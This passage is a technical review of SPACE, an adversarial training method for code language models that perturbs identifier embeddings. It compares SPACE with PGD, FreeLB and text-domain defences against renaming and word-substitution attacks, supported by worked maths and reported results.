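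Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only to make a classifier generalise better. They did not present it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. SPACE uses a method derived from theirs and does claim to protect against attackers, who can change only the program's text.

### The worst perturbation of a given length

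Let $E$ be the matrix of embeddings for one input and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $E$, a matrix of the same size. If the loss is locally linear, which means that it rises and falls in a straight line over short distances, then adding a perturbation $\delta$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(E+\delta)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}(E)+\langle G,\delta\rangle ,$$

where $\langle G,\delta\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. The worst perturbation is the one that makes this sum as large as possible without exceeding the permitted length $\epsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

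$$\langle G,\delta\rangle\;\le\;\|G\|_F\,\|\delta\|_F\;\le\;\epsilon\,\|G\|_F .$$

Both inequalities become equalities only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $G$ and has the full length $\epsilon$. The solution is therefore

$$\delta^{*}=\epsilon\,\frac{G}{\|G\|_F}.$$

Suppose the input is a single word with a two-dimensional embedding, and the gradient is $G = (0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The perturbation (0.08, −0.06) has the same length but is perpendicular to the gradient, so it leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation.

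With several words, the limit $\epsilon$ applies to the whole matrix, and words that affect the loss more move further. For example, if two words have gradients of length 0.4 and 0.3, they move by $0.8\epsilon$ and $0.6\epsilon$.

### Several shorter steps

Because the gradient changes with distance, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Despite its name, in adversarial training it climbs the loss:

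$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\eta\,\frac{G(\delta_t)}{\|G(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the length of a step and $G(\delta_t)$ is the gradient at the current perturbation. The projection $\Pi$ leaves the perturbation unchanged if its length is at most $\epsilon$ and otherwise shrinks it to length $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a perturbation of (0.09, 0.12) has length 0.15, so the projection shrinks it to (0.06, 0.08).

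The loss may have many peaks, and PGD isn't guaranteed to reach the highest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended at different peaks of very similar height. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, found much the same with RoBERTa on text, where 100 random starts led to almost the same loss. This is encouraging for CodeBERT, which has the same architecture as RoBERTa. But the evidence is experimental, so Li and colleagues go too far when they write that the literature has proved that PGD can solve the problem.

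After finding a perturbation, the trainer holds it fixed and updates the weights in the usual way. The new weights can have a different worst perturbation, but the update does not need to account for that change. A slight shift away from a maximum has no first-order effect on the loss in any direction where the perturbation is free to move, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. This follows from Danskin's theorem when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

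Adversarial training made image models more robust but less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images, while adversarial training gave 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. On text, adversarial training has often improved clean accuracy, as it did for Miyato and colleagues. SPACE aims to improve both accuracy and robustness, which relies on code models responding to adversarial training more like text models than like image models.

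A single large step is also risky if the goal is robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step perturbations could overfit to them and have no resistance to PGD. *SORA* (2026), which studies image models, calls this catastrophic overfitting and includes one-step training as a baseline that has this problem. But when perturbations are small, the loss is often nearly linear, so one step finds almost the same perturbation as several.

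### How FreeLB reuses each backward pass

PGD with $K$ steps runs the model forwards and backwards $K$ times to find the perturbation, and once more to update the weights. Ordinary training needs only one such pass. *Fast is better than free* (2020) estimates that $K$-step adversarial training is typically $K$ times slower than ordinary training, which is a serious drawback for a large model.

Much of this work is redundant. A backward pass goes from the loss down to the input and calculates how the loss depends on each layer's output. These results give the gradient for each layer's weights and, at the input, the gradient for the embeddings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the two gradients share most of their chain-rule calculations, so one pass can supply both. Ordinary PGD discards the gradient for the weights in every pass but the last.

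Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used both in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Their method processes each batch several times in a row and updates the weights and the perturbation after every pass. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was about as robust as PGD training and required little more computation than ordinary training. It is still used as a baseline, for instance in *SORA*, which repeats each batch eight times and trains for only ten epochs.

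Zhu and colleagues object that the weights and the perturbation are then always slightly out of date with respect to each other, because each gradient comes from the values before the latest update. In FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch", the weights stay fixed while the perturbation changes:

1. FreeLB starts with a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. It runs the model forwards and backwards on the perturbed embeddings. It adds $1/K$ of the gradient for the weights to a running total, and uses the gradient for the embeddings to take one PGD step.
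3. After $K$ passes, it updates the weights once with the total.

The update therefore uses the average gradient over all the perturbations along the way:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(E+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, with $K$ slightly different versions of each input. The last PGD step produces $\delta_K$, but the model never trains on it because the sum stops at $\delta_{K-1}$.

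With $K=3$, FreeLB needs three passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training and four for PGD with a separate weight update. SPACE uses FreeLB with $K=3$ in all its experiments. For defect detection, Li and colleagues train on 21,000 functions in batches of 16 for five epochs, which takes about 6,600 weight updates and 19,700 passes. They could do this on a single graphics card.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network in each pass during training. If different parts are off in every pass, each PGD step attacks a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts off for all $K$ passes. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this raised RoBERTa-large's score from 69.31 to 71.12, compared with 67.57 with ordinary training.

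The main evaluation of FreeLB used GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks. BERT-base's overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Results varied by task. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large rose from 85.61 to 88.13, but on the sentiment task it gained only 0.23 points, from a baseline of 96.56. BERT-base's accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell by 1.3 points.

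Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the loss could rise within a small distance of each clean input. The median rise on CoLA was 0.00061 after ordinary training, 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.01282 after PGD training. PGD was therefore far worse than ordinary training on CoLA, although it was slightly better on RTE. These figures measure robustness to perturbed vectors. Zhu and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy and did not try to produce real adversarial texts.

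### Why SPACE perturbs only identifiers

FreeLB can be applied to code without any changes, and Li and colleagues use it this way as a baseline. It treats every sub-word alike, so the embeddings of `while`, `<`, `(` and `nbits` can all move, and each occurrence of `nbits` can move in a different direction. Li and colleagues have two objections to this approach.

One reason for perturbing only identifiers, according to Li and colleagues, is that a small perturbation of a keyword could change what the code does, and with it the correct answer. This can't be literally true, because adding a vector inside the model doesn't change the program, but it makes sense as a concern about what the model learns. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer throughout a small region around each embedding. If the region around `<` extended far enough towards `<=`, the model might learn to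 ignore the difference between a correct loop and one that reads past the end of an array. Although `<` is an operator and not a keyword, a method that perturbs only identifiers doesn't perturb it either.

The evidence for this objection is thin. Li and colleagues support it by citing *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018), which covers sentiment classification and grammatical-error detection in ordinary text. Sato and colleagues were addressing a different problem, that people can't interpret a perturbation that points towards no particular word. They restrict each word's perturbation to combinations of the directions towards existing words, in practice its ten nearest neighbours. The result for "good" and "bad" also suggests that training may partly reduce the danger, since it can push apart embeddings that the model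 has to distinguish.

The other objection is that separate perturbations give several embeddings to a single name. In a real program, every occurrence of `nbits` uses the same entries of the embedding table. If the embeddings at the declaration and at the later use move in different directions, the input is more like a function that declares one variable and uses a different, undeclared one. Renaming a variable can never produce such a function, and a compiler would reject it.

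SPACE therefore follows two rules:

- It adds perturbations only to identifiers.
- It keeps one perturbation for each identifier and copies it to all occurrences.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a Python function, `is_substring(string_a, string_b)`, which returns `string_a.find(string_b) != -1`. The tokenizer splits `string_a` into `string`, `_` and `a`, so its perturbation is a matrix with three rows, one for each sub-word. SPACE adds the same matrix to the embeddings of `string_a` in both the function's first line and the return statement. The sub-word `string` also occurs in `string_b` and `is_substring`, but it gets different perturbations there because these are different identifiers. Likewise, renaming `string_a` leaves `string_b` unchanged.

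Li and colleagues always apply the two rules together. Their comparisons with plain embedding training can't show how much each rule contributes.

### A variable that occurs twice

For example, a variable that is a single sub-word might occur twice in a program, with two-dimensional embeddings and a loss gradient of (0.3, 0.4) at one occurrence and (0.3, −0.4) at the other. If nothing else in the program is perturbed, increasing the first coordinate at either occurrence raises the loss, but increasing the second coordinate raises it at one occurrence and lowers it at the other.

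Plain embedding training follows each gradient separately. One occurrence moves up and the other down, so the two drift apart. SPACE has a single vector to adjust, and by the chain rule its gradient is the sum over the places where it appears:

$$(0.3,\,0.4)+(0.3,\,-0.4)=(0.6,\,0)$$

The disagreement cancels, and both occurrences move together along the first coordinate. With a step of length 0.1, the numbers are as follows:

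| Perturbation | At one occurrence | At the other | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, total length 0.1 | (0.042, 0.057) | (0.042, −0.057) | 0.071 |
| Shared, total length 0.1 | (0.071, 0) | (0.071, 0) | 0.042 |
| Shared, length 0.1 at each occurrence | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.060 |

At equal total length, a perturbation shared by both occurrences of the variable raises the loss 40% less than separate perturbations do. The extra rise came from perturbing the two occurrences differently, which no attacker who renames the variable could do. Plain embedding training would therefore partly train the model to resist an impossible attack. The bottom row shows SPACE's actual step, which sets the length of the identifier's perturbation to 0.1 before copying it to both occurrences, giving a total length of 0.141.

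If the gradients at the two occurrences were exactly opposite, they would sum to zero, so to a first approximation a shared perturbation could not raise the loss, although separate perturbations could.

DAMP, the renaming attack by Yefet and colleagues, uses the same summed gradient as SPACE, but chooses among real names rather than all vectors of a given length.

### SPACE's algorithm line by line

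In Li and colleagues' training procedure, a program has $n$ sub-words and $m$ identifiers, identifier $i$ has $k_i$ sub-words, and each embedding has length $d$.

- **Lines 1–3** initialise the weights, which here come from CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, and start the loops over epochs and batches.
- **Lines 4–6** create a perturbation $\delta^i_0$ for each identifier, a matrix of $k_i$ rows and $d$ columns, and fill it with zeros.
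- **Line 7** sets the running total of the gradient for the weights to zero.
- **Line 8** starts the loop over the $K$ passes.
- **Lines 9–13** build the perturbation for the whole program. They begin with an $n \times d$ matrix of zeros and go through all the positions. Where a position holds the $j$-th sub-word of identifier $i$, they copy in row $j$ of that identifier's perturbation. All other positions, including keywords, operators and punctuation, keep their zeros.
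- **Line 14** runs the model on the perturbed program and adds $1/K$ of the gradient for the weights to the total.
- **Lines 15–18** calculate the gradient for each identifier's perturbation, take a step of length $\eta$ along it, and shrink the result if it exceeds $\epsilon$. The gradient is the sum over all occurrences, as in the example.
- **Line 19** ends the loop over the passes.
- **Line 20** updates the weights with the total.
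- **Lines 21–23** end the remaining loops and return the trained weights.

Since the perturbations start at zero, the first of the $K$ passes, as printed, trains on the clean program. With $K=3$, the weight update is the gradient of

$$\tfrac13\,\mathcal{L}(E)+\tfrac13\,\mathcal{L}(E+\delta_1)+\tfrac13\,\mathcal{L}(E+\delta_2),$$

with the perturbations held fixed. A third of every update is therefore ordinary training, and the other two thirds use perturbations that are one and two steps long. The third step produces $\delta_3$, which the algorithm discards. FreeLB, by contrast, starts from a random perturbation with a typical length of about $0.58\epsilon$, so its first pass is already slightly off the clean input.

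The min-max formula contains only the worst case, but SPACE also trains on the original programs, as the more successful discrete methods do. These programs account for a third of the update, and some of SPACE's clean accuracy may depend on them, though Li and colleagues don't test a version trained without them.

The printed algorithm also departs from the formula in how it limits the perturbation. The formula has one limit for the whole matrix, while line 17 has one for each identifier. If identifier $i$ occurs $c_i$ times, the length of the whole perturbation is

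$$\|\delta\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,\|\delta^i\|_F^2}\;\le\;\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i}\,.$$

A program with five identifiers that each occur four times could have a perturbation of length $\sqrt{20}\,\epsilon$, or about $4.5\epsilon$. Longer programs therefore allow larger total perturbations. Line 17 also gives each identifier a step of the same length, whether its gradient is large or tiny. Plain embedding training would mostly move the names that most affect the prediction, whereas SPACE moves a loop counter as far as it moves the function's name. There is some logic in this, because an attacker can rename the loop counter just as freely.

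Li and colleagues report the number of steps and the step length, which is 0.0005 for defect detection, but they give no value for $\epsilon$, so it is unclear how much the limit affects training. If $\epsilon$ is at least twice the step length, the projection never changes a perturbation that the model trains on.

Line 20 subtracts the total gradient without multiplying it by the learning rate, which the algorithm lists as an input but never uses. This is surely a misprint. The notation describes one program at a time, so it is unclear whether a variable `i` in one function shares its perturbation with an unrelated `i` in another function of the same batch. It should not, since renaming one doesn't rename the other. The algorithm also doesn't mention dropout, which made a clear difference to FreeLB. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should check these details, and the starting value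 of the perturbations, in the code that Li and colleagues released.

The SPACE paper describes its method as easy to add to existing training with a few lines of code. This is fair for the training loop, but lines 10–13 require the positions of each identifier, so the trainer still needs a tool that can find identifiers in each programming language. The tool has to run only once per program, before training, and doesn't have to rewrite the program.

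### What "semantics-preserving" means for a vector

Nobody can compile or run a perturbed embedding to check that its behaviour has stayed the same. When Li and colleagues call their perturbations semantics-preserving, they mean that the perturbations follow the same pattern as renaming. In symbols, SPACE permits the matrices $\delta$ for which

$$\delta[p]=\begin{cases}\delta^i[j] & \text{if position } p \text{ holds sub-word } j \text{ of identifier } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \|\delta^i\|_F\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i .$$

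This constrains the vectors but doesn't guarantee anything about the program, so we can only assume that the correct answer stays the same. Similarly, for text, Zhu and colleagues keep the perturbation small and explicitly assume that the prediction should not change.

The pattern leaves out some conditions that real renaming has to meet. Two variables in the same scope can't share a name, but SPACE doesn't stop the embeddings of two identifiers from moving towards each other, although such short steps are unlikely to make them identical. Real renaming also has to leave some names unchanged. In `string_a.find(string_b)`, for example, renaming `find` would break the program because it is a built-in Python method. SPACE's identifiers include function names, but Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they include `find`.

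For some tasks, names from the code are part of the question or the answer. When Li and colleagues built a test set of renamed programs for code question answering, they also had to rename the identifiers mentioned in the questions and answers to keep the answers correct. The training algorithm, as printed, has no corresponding step. It perturbs a name in the code but leaves the expected answer unchanged, even though that answer may contain the name.

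## Why can a vector that matches no program stand in for a renamed variable?

A SPACE perturbation follows the pattern of a renaming but produces a vector that matches no name, while an attacker can only use real names. Training on such vectors could still protect a model in two ways. The perturbations could be large enough to reach the vectors of the new names, so that the model has already trained on something at least as harmful. Or the training could make the model less sensitive to names, including those far beyond the reach of any perturbation. Li and colleagues don't state either argument, but both follow from their algorithm with a little algebra. Their published settings make the first argument very hard to defend, so the case for SPACE has to depend mostly on the second.

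### Writing a renaming as a perturbation

Suppose a programmer renames a variable from $u$ to $v$, and both names have $k$ sub-words. The program keeps its length, so every other sub-word stays where it was. At each occurrence of the variable, the embeddings of $v$ replace those of $u$, which is the same as adding the displacement

$$\Delta=\phi(v)-\phi(u),$$

a matrix of $k$ rows and $d$ columns. If `i` has the embedding (0.2, 0.5) and `j` has (0.5, 0.1), then renaming `i` to `j` adds (0.3, −0.4) at every occurrence and nothing anywhere else. SPACE's perturbations have exactly this form.

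The displacement in this example has length 0.5. If the limit $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5, the renamed program is therefore one of the points that SPACE may choose. Let $S_\epsilon$ be the set of perturbations SPACE permits, and $R_\epsilon$ the set of renamed programs in which no variable's displacement is longer than $\epsilon$. Then

$$\max_{\delta\in S_\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(E+\delta)\;\ge\;\max_{X'\in R_\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\phi(X')),$$

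because a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. A model with a low loss at the worst permitted vector would also have a low loss on every renaming in $R_\epsilon$, even if the attacker renamed several variables at once. Nobody would need to write out any of the renamed programs.

The inequality holds for the true maximum, which a few gradient steps only approximate. It also assumes that the displacement is the same at every occurrence, which is not quite true of real tokenizers. CodeBERT's tokenizer treats a space before a word as part of the sub-word, so the `s` in `return s` and the `s` in `(s` have different entries in the embedding table. Renaming `s` to `t` therefore adds a different displacement after a space than after a bracket. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), which attacks code language models by replacing identifiers, handles this with an explicit rule. In its example, a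 tokenizer has merged a bracket with a name, and the attack changes `(query` to `(number`, keeping the bracket. The displacements at different occurrences may well be similar, but SPACE's single shared perturbation can match only one of them exactly.

### How far the perturbations reach

For defect detection, SPACE takes steps of only 0.0005. The unstated limit $\epsilon$ matters little here because it can only shorten a perturbation. The model therefore trains on three perturbations of each identifier, with lengths of 0, 0.0005 and at most 0.001.

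The next thing to know is how far apart the names are. There seems to be no published figure for CodeBERT or RoBERTa, although anyone with the weights could calculate it in minutes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances for BERT-tiny, a very small relative of these models with 30,522 tokens. It used the largest difference in any single coordinate, which is never greater than the ordinary Euclidean distance, so its figures are lower bounds on the distances that matter here:

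| | Length |
|---|---|
| SPACE's longest perturbation of one identifier | 0.001 |
| Closest two tokens in BERT-tiny | at least 0.030 |
| Median token to its nearest neighbour | at least 0.106 |

On this scale, SPACE's longest perturbation covers at most a thirtieth of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary. To cover that distance in two steps, each step would have to be 0.015 long, 30 times its actual length. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses perturbations of about the same size and states that they do not represent word substitutions.

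Distances between embeddings in one model may not hold in another. *Split-and-Denoise* (2023) found that tokens lie much further apart in T5 Small than in BERT Base or GPT-2 Medium. But CodeBERT's embeddings would have to be extraordinarily close together for SPACE's perturbations to reach another name. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so two embeddings 0.001 apart would differ by only about 0.00004 per number. Even much larger perturbations might not end up near a different name, since most directions don't lead to one. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) added large random noise to BERT's embeddings to hide the words, and found that a nearest-neighbour search could still recover the original token.

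The steps for code search are shorter still. Li and colleagues tuned them on validation data for each language, and for CodeBERT they chose 0.0005 for Ruby and 0.00005 for the other five languages. In all six, SPACE more than halved the drop in search quality caused by rewriting the programs. If the protection came from covering the new names, a tenfold reduction in step length should have made a clear difference.

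SPACE almost certainly doesn't train on anything as bad as a real renaming, unless the released code uses much larger perturbations than the paper describes.

### Penalising the slope

The alternative argument depends on how steeply the loss rises, and not on how far the perturbations go. Let $G_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation of identifier $i$, summed over its occurrences. Over a distance of 0.001 the gradient should hardly change, so a step of length $\eta$ along it raises the loss by about $\eta\|G_i\|$, and two steps raise it by about $2\eta\|G_i\|$. With three passes, SPACE therefore minimises approximately

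$$\tfrac13\Big[\mathcal{L}+\Big(\mathcal{L}+\eta\sum_i\|G_i\|\Big)+\Big(\mathcal{L}+2\eta\sum_i\|G_i\|\Big)\Big]=\mathcal{L}+\eta\sum_i\|G_i\| .$$

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the slope for every identifier. As with PGD, the result still holds when the perturbations are held fixed during the weight update.

Now suppose that an attacker renames the variables, with displacements $\Delta_i$. To first order, the loss changes by

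$$\sum_i\langle G_i,\Delta_i\rangle\;\le\;\sum_i\|G_i\|\,\|\Delta_i\| .$$

A smaller slope lowers this bound for every possible name, near or far. The step length only sets the weight of the penalty, so it no longer has to match the distance to a name.

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. If the slope of the loss for one variable is 0.3 and the new name is 1 unit away, the loss rises by at most 0.3 to first order, and the probability stays at or above 0.67. If training halves the slope, the probability stays at or above 0.77, even though the perturbations in training would have raised the loss by no more than 0.0003.

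*STRATA* (2020), an attack on code2seq, found a tight correlation between the length of a token's embedding and the damage the token does when it replaces a variable name. This is roughly what one would expect from the bound, since longer embeddings generally involve longer displacements.

However, the penalty is very small. For a program with ten identifiers that each have a slope of 0.3, it is 10 × 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0015, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.105. A penalty this small can do little more than steer training among sets of weights that fit the training programs about equally well. A model as large as CodeBERT may have many such sets. But Li and colleagues do not report slopes before and after training, so it is unclear how much SPACE reduces them.

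The result of Li and colleagues' experiment with random perturbations is also hard to explain with this argument. Random perturbations of this size should barely penalize the slope, because their effects on the loss average out. But when Li and colleagues applied random perturbations in SPACE's pattern to GraphCodeBERT, the success rate of the MHM attack fell from 55.17% to 50.27%. SPACE lowered it to 44.32%, so the random perturbations achieved nearly half of SPACE's improvement. The paper doesn't give the length of the random perturbations, so they may have been longer. Averaging three passes per update could also help by itself. The drop could even be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run.

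### When a small slope is misleading

A name is a long way from its neighbours, and the loss needn't rise in a straight line over that distance. There is a specific reason to expect it to rise faster. In a yes-or-no task, the probability of the correct label depends on a margin $z$, the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|=(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\| .$$

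A confident model's loss has a small slope simply because $1-p$ is small. The model in the example has a margin of 2.20, and if its loss has a slope of 0.3, its margin has a slope of 3. A renaming that moves the embedding 1 unit in the worst direction would lower the margin to −0.80 and cause an error, although the small slope of the loss made the model look safe.

A model could even reduce the penalty without becoming any more robust. Suppose it doubles all its scores, which changes none of its answers:

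| | Original scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Probability after renaming, estimated from the slope | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Actual probability after renaming | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The slope falls by about three quarters, but the model still gets the same renaming wrong. These figures assume the margin changes linearly. In a real network it also curves, which could make the estimate better or worse.

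Measurements on text suggest that embedding-space training does more than raise confidence. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the loss could rise near each example, using only examples that all their models classified correctly. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the median rise was 0.0102 after ordinary training and 0.0036 after embedding-space training with FreeLB. The median loss on the clean examples went up slightly, from 0.0019 to 0.0027, whereas it would have fallen if FreeLB had only made the model more confident. On CoLA, FreeLB also made the loss flatter and confidence slightly lower. These measurements cover only small distances, so they don't show how the model behaves at the embedding of a neighboring word.

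### Changes that SPACE cannot express

Many renamings change the number of sub-words. If a variable occurs 20 times and its new name has four sub-words instead of one, the program grows by 60 sub-words. The matrices for the original and renamed programs then have different numbers of rows, so there is no displacement to calculate, and most of the remaining sub-words move to new positions. A longer name may also cut off the end of a function that just fitted before, because Li and colleagues limit the input to CodeBERT to 512 sub-words for defect detection, and GraphCodeBERT's code to 384.

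Inserting a statement causes the same problem on a larger scale. If an attacker puts `int unused;` before `return sum;`, the row that held `return` now holds `int`, and everything after it shifts. Text-CRS, a method that seeks guarantees of robustness for text classifiers, treats an insertion as a combination of reordered rows and perturbed embeddings, but *CERT-ED* (2024) objects that limits on such combinations don't correspond neatly to limits on edits. In a text of 200 words followed by blank padding, inserting a word at the front moves all 200 words by one place and one padding row by 200 places, for a total of 400, while adding the same word at the end moves nothing. The measured size of a single edit therefore depends heavily on where it is made.

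Neither argument covers reordering two independent statements. Reordering needs no new sub-words, but it moves existing ones, including keywords and punctuation. SPACE never moves an embedding to another position in the sequence, and it never perturbs the embeddings of keywords or punctuation.

Replacing `for` with `while` moves the keyword's embedding and also changes the loop's punctuation and structure. Plain embedding training penalises the slope at keywords and SPACE doesn't, so the slope argument predicts that plain training should cope better with rewritten loops. A model that relies less on names might even rely more on keywords, which would make it more sensitive to this kind of rewrite. Li and colleagues nonetheless found SPACE more robust on test programs that combined several kinds of rewrite, which the slope argument alone doesn't explain.

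### Larger perturbations on text

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a different group from the one that developed SPACE, tested directly whether larger perturbations give more protection. They trained BERT to sort news articles by topic, then attacked it with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words with similar ones. The table gives accuracy under attack for different values of $\epsilon$, the limit on the perturbation of the whole text:

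| Limit $\epsilon$ | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.1% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Removing the limit gave the same results as a limit of 1, because the number and length of the steps already restricted the perturbation. Accuracy on clean articles was between 94.9% and 95.5% throughout, above the undefended model's 94.5%.

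FreeLB's results with perturbations limited to 0.01 are encouraging for SPACE, which uses the same training scheme. If BERT's token embeddings are spaced similarly to BERT-tiny's, a perturbation that small can't turn one word's embedding into another's, yet accuracy rose by 11.4 points under one attack and 16.4 under the other. This supports the argument about sensitivity. PGD gained much less at the same limit, so the details of the training also matter.

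Larger perturbations usually helped more, although not for FreeLB under BERT-Attack. SPACE may therefore lose some robustness by keeping its perturbations so small. For a program with five identifiers that each occur four times, SPACE's total perturbation is at most 0.0045, less than half the smallest limit in the table.

Li, Xu and colleagues removed FreeLB's limit and raised the number of steps to 30. This increased accuracy under TextFooler to 51.5%, the best of all the defences they compared, but accuracy on clean articles peaked at five steps. They suggest that too many steps make the perturbed text too unlike the original, so the model trains on examples it will never be given. *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) likewise found that longer steps slightly lowered clean accuracy, and concluded that the effect of step length on robustness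 needs further study.

Even with thirty steps of its usual length, SPACE would perturb embeddings by at most 0.0145, about half the distance between BERT-tiny's two closest tokens. Testing the covering argument on code would therefore require longer steps as well as more of them.

### Choosing a better shape

A larger ball covers more names, but it also takes in a great many vectors that lie near no name at all. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, argue that a good set of perturbations should include every permitted substitute while leaving out as much else as possible. They use the convex hull of the substitutes, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. Every point in it is a weighted average

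$$\sum_j w_j\,\phi(v_j),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1,$$

where the $v_j$ are the original word and its synonyms. Training adjusts the weights to raise the loss, and an extra term favours weights concentrated on a single word, so that the result stays close to a real substitution. Without this term, the accuracy of one network under an attack called PWWS was 61.6%, compared with 75.7% at the setting they chose.

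For a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, the shape made an enormous difference:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% |
| Ball around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% |
| Smallest box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% |
| Real synonyms chosen by gradient | 83.2% | 72.5% |
| Convex hull of the synonyms | 82.5% | 79.0% |

Dong and colleagues tried balls with radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result, so a badly chosen radius probably doesn't explain the low figure. Training on real synonyms chosen by gradient is the closest equivalent of DAMP's renaming, and it protected the network far better than the ball did. Training on the hull can reduce larger models' clean accuracy, though. It raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

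The comparison also favours the hull because Dong and colleagues trained with the same synonym lists that the attacker used. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave the defender a different list, the hull method's accuracy under TextFooler was 28.2%, compared with 39.0% when the lists matched. FreeLB, which uses no list, reached 31.6% in their main comparison and 51.5% with the longer search. A ball can therefore be the better choice when the defender doesn't know which substitutes the attacker will try. Code is much closer to this case, because a variable can take almost any name that isn't in use. A hull around all the possible names would include most of the space between the entries of the embedding table, and would lose much of its advantage.

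Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found that changing the text itself gave better robustness, while perturbing the embeddings improved generalisation. Li, Xu and colleagues also found that training on adversarial texts gave better robustness when the embedding perturbations were small, with 38.6% accuracy under TextFooler against 31.6% for FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings. With larger perturbations, limited to a size of 1, FreeLB did better than training on adversarial texts, reaching 45.8%.

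For clean accuracy, it hardly seems to matter whether a perturbation points towards a real word. When Sato and colleagues allowed only directions towards existing words, the error rate on IMDB film reviews was 6.08%, compared with 6.12% when perturbations could point in any direction. The restriction helped more on Rotten Tomatoes, where the error fell from 15.84% to 14.24%, and slightly hurt on DBpedia. The unrestricted perturbations were also too short to require reaching another word. Their length was limited to 5 for a whole review, or about 0.32 per word if spread evenly over 239 words, while an embedding of 256 numbers with unit variance is about 16 long. The gains in accuracy evidently didn't depend on reaching another word.

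Sato and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack, so their results don't settle whether direction matters for robustness. They do show a risk specific to text. In one positive review, the perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse", a substitution that could change the correct label. Renaming a variable carries no such risk in defect detection, so a trainer could use much longer perturbations towards real names without making the label wrong.

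## Does the method improve both accuracy and robustness?

In Li and colleagues' 2022 experiments, SPACE improved both accuracy and robustness. It raised the clean scores of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on all three tasks tested, and attacks on GraphCodeBERT succeeded less often. The evidence for accuracy is weaker than the evidence for robustness. On defect detection, the clean gain was about 106 more correct answers out of 2,700 for CodeBERT and 56 for GraphCodeBERT. Each figure comes from one training run, and the dataset has many wrong labels.

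### Three tasks without an attack

Li and colleagues compared SPACE with ordinary fine-tuning and with plain embedding training, which perturbs every token freely. They tested defect detection, code search and question answering.

In code search, the model receives an English query and ranks every function in a database, which ranges in size from 4,360 functions for Ruby to 52,660 for PHP. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query earns 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the MRR is the average over all queries, here multiplied by 100. The question-answering tests use the CodeQA dataset, with a decoder added to each model to write the answers. The table gives the BLEU score for these answers, which measures word overlap.

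| Task | Model | Ordinary | Plain embedding training | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (accuracy) | CodeBERT | 62.08 | 64.85 | 66.01 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 64.06 | 64.45 | 66.12 |
| Code search (MRR, six languages) | CodeBERT | 69.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
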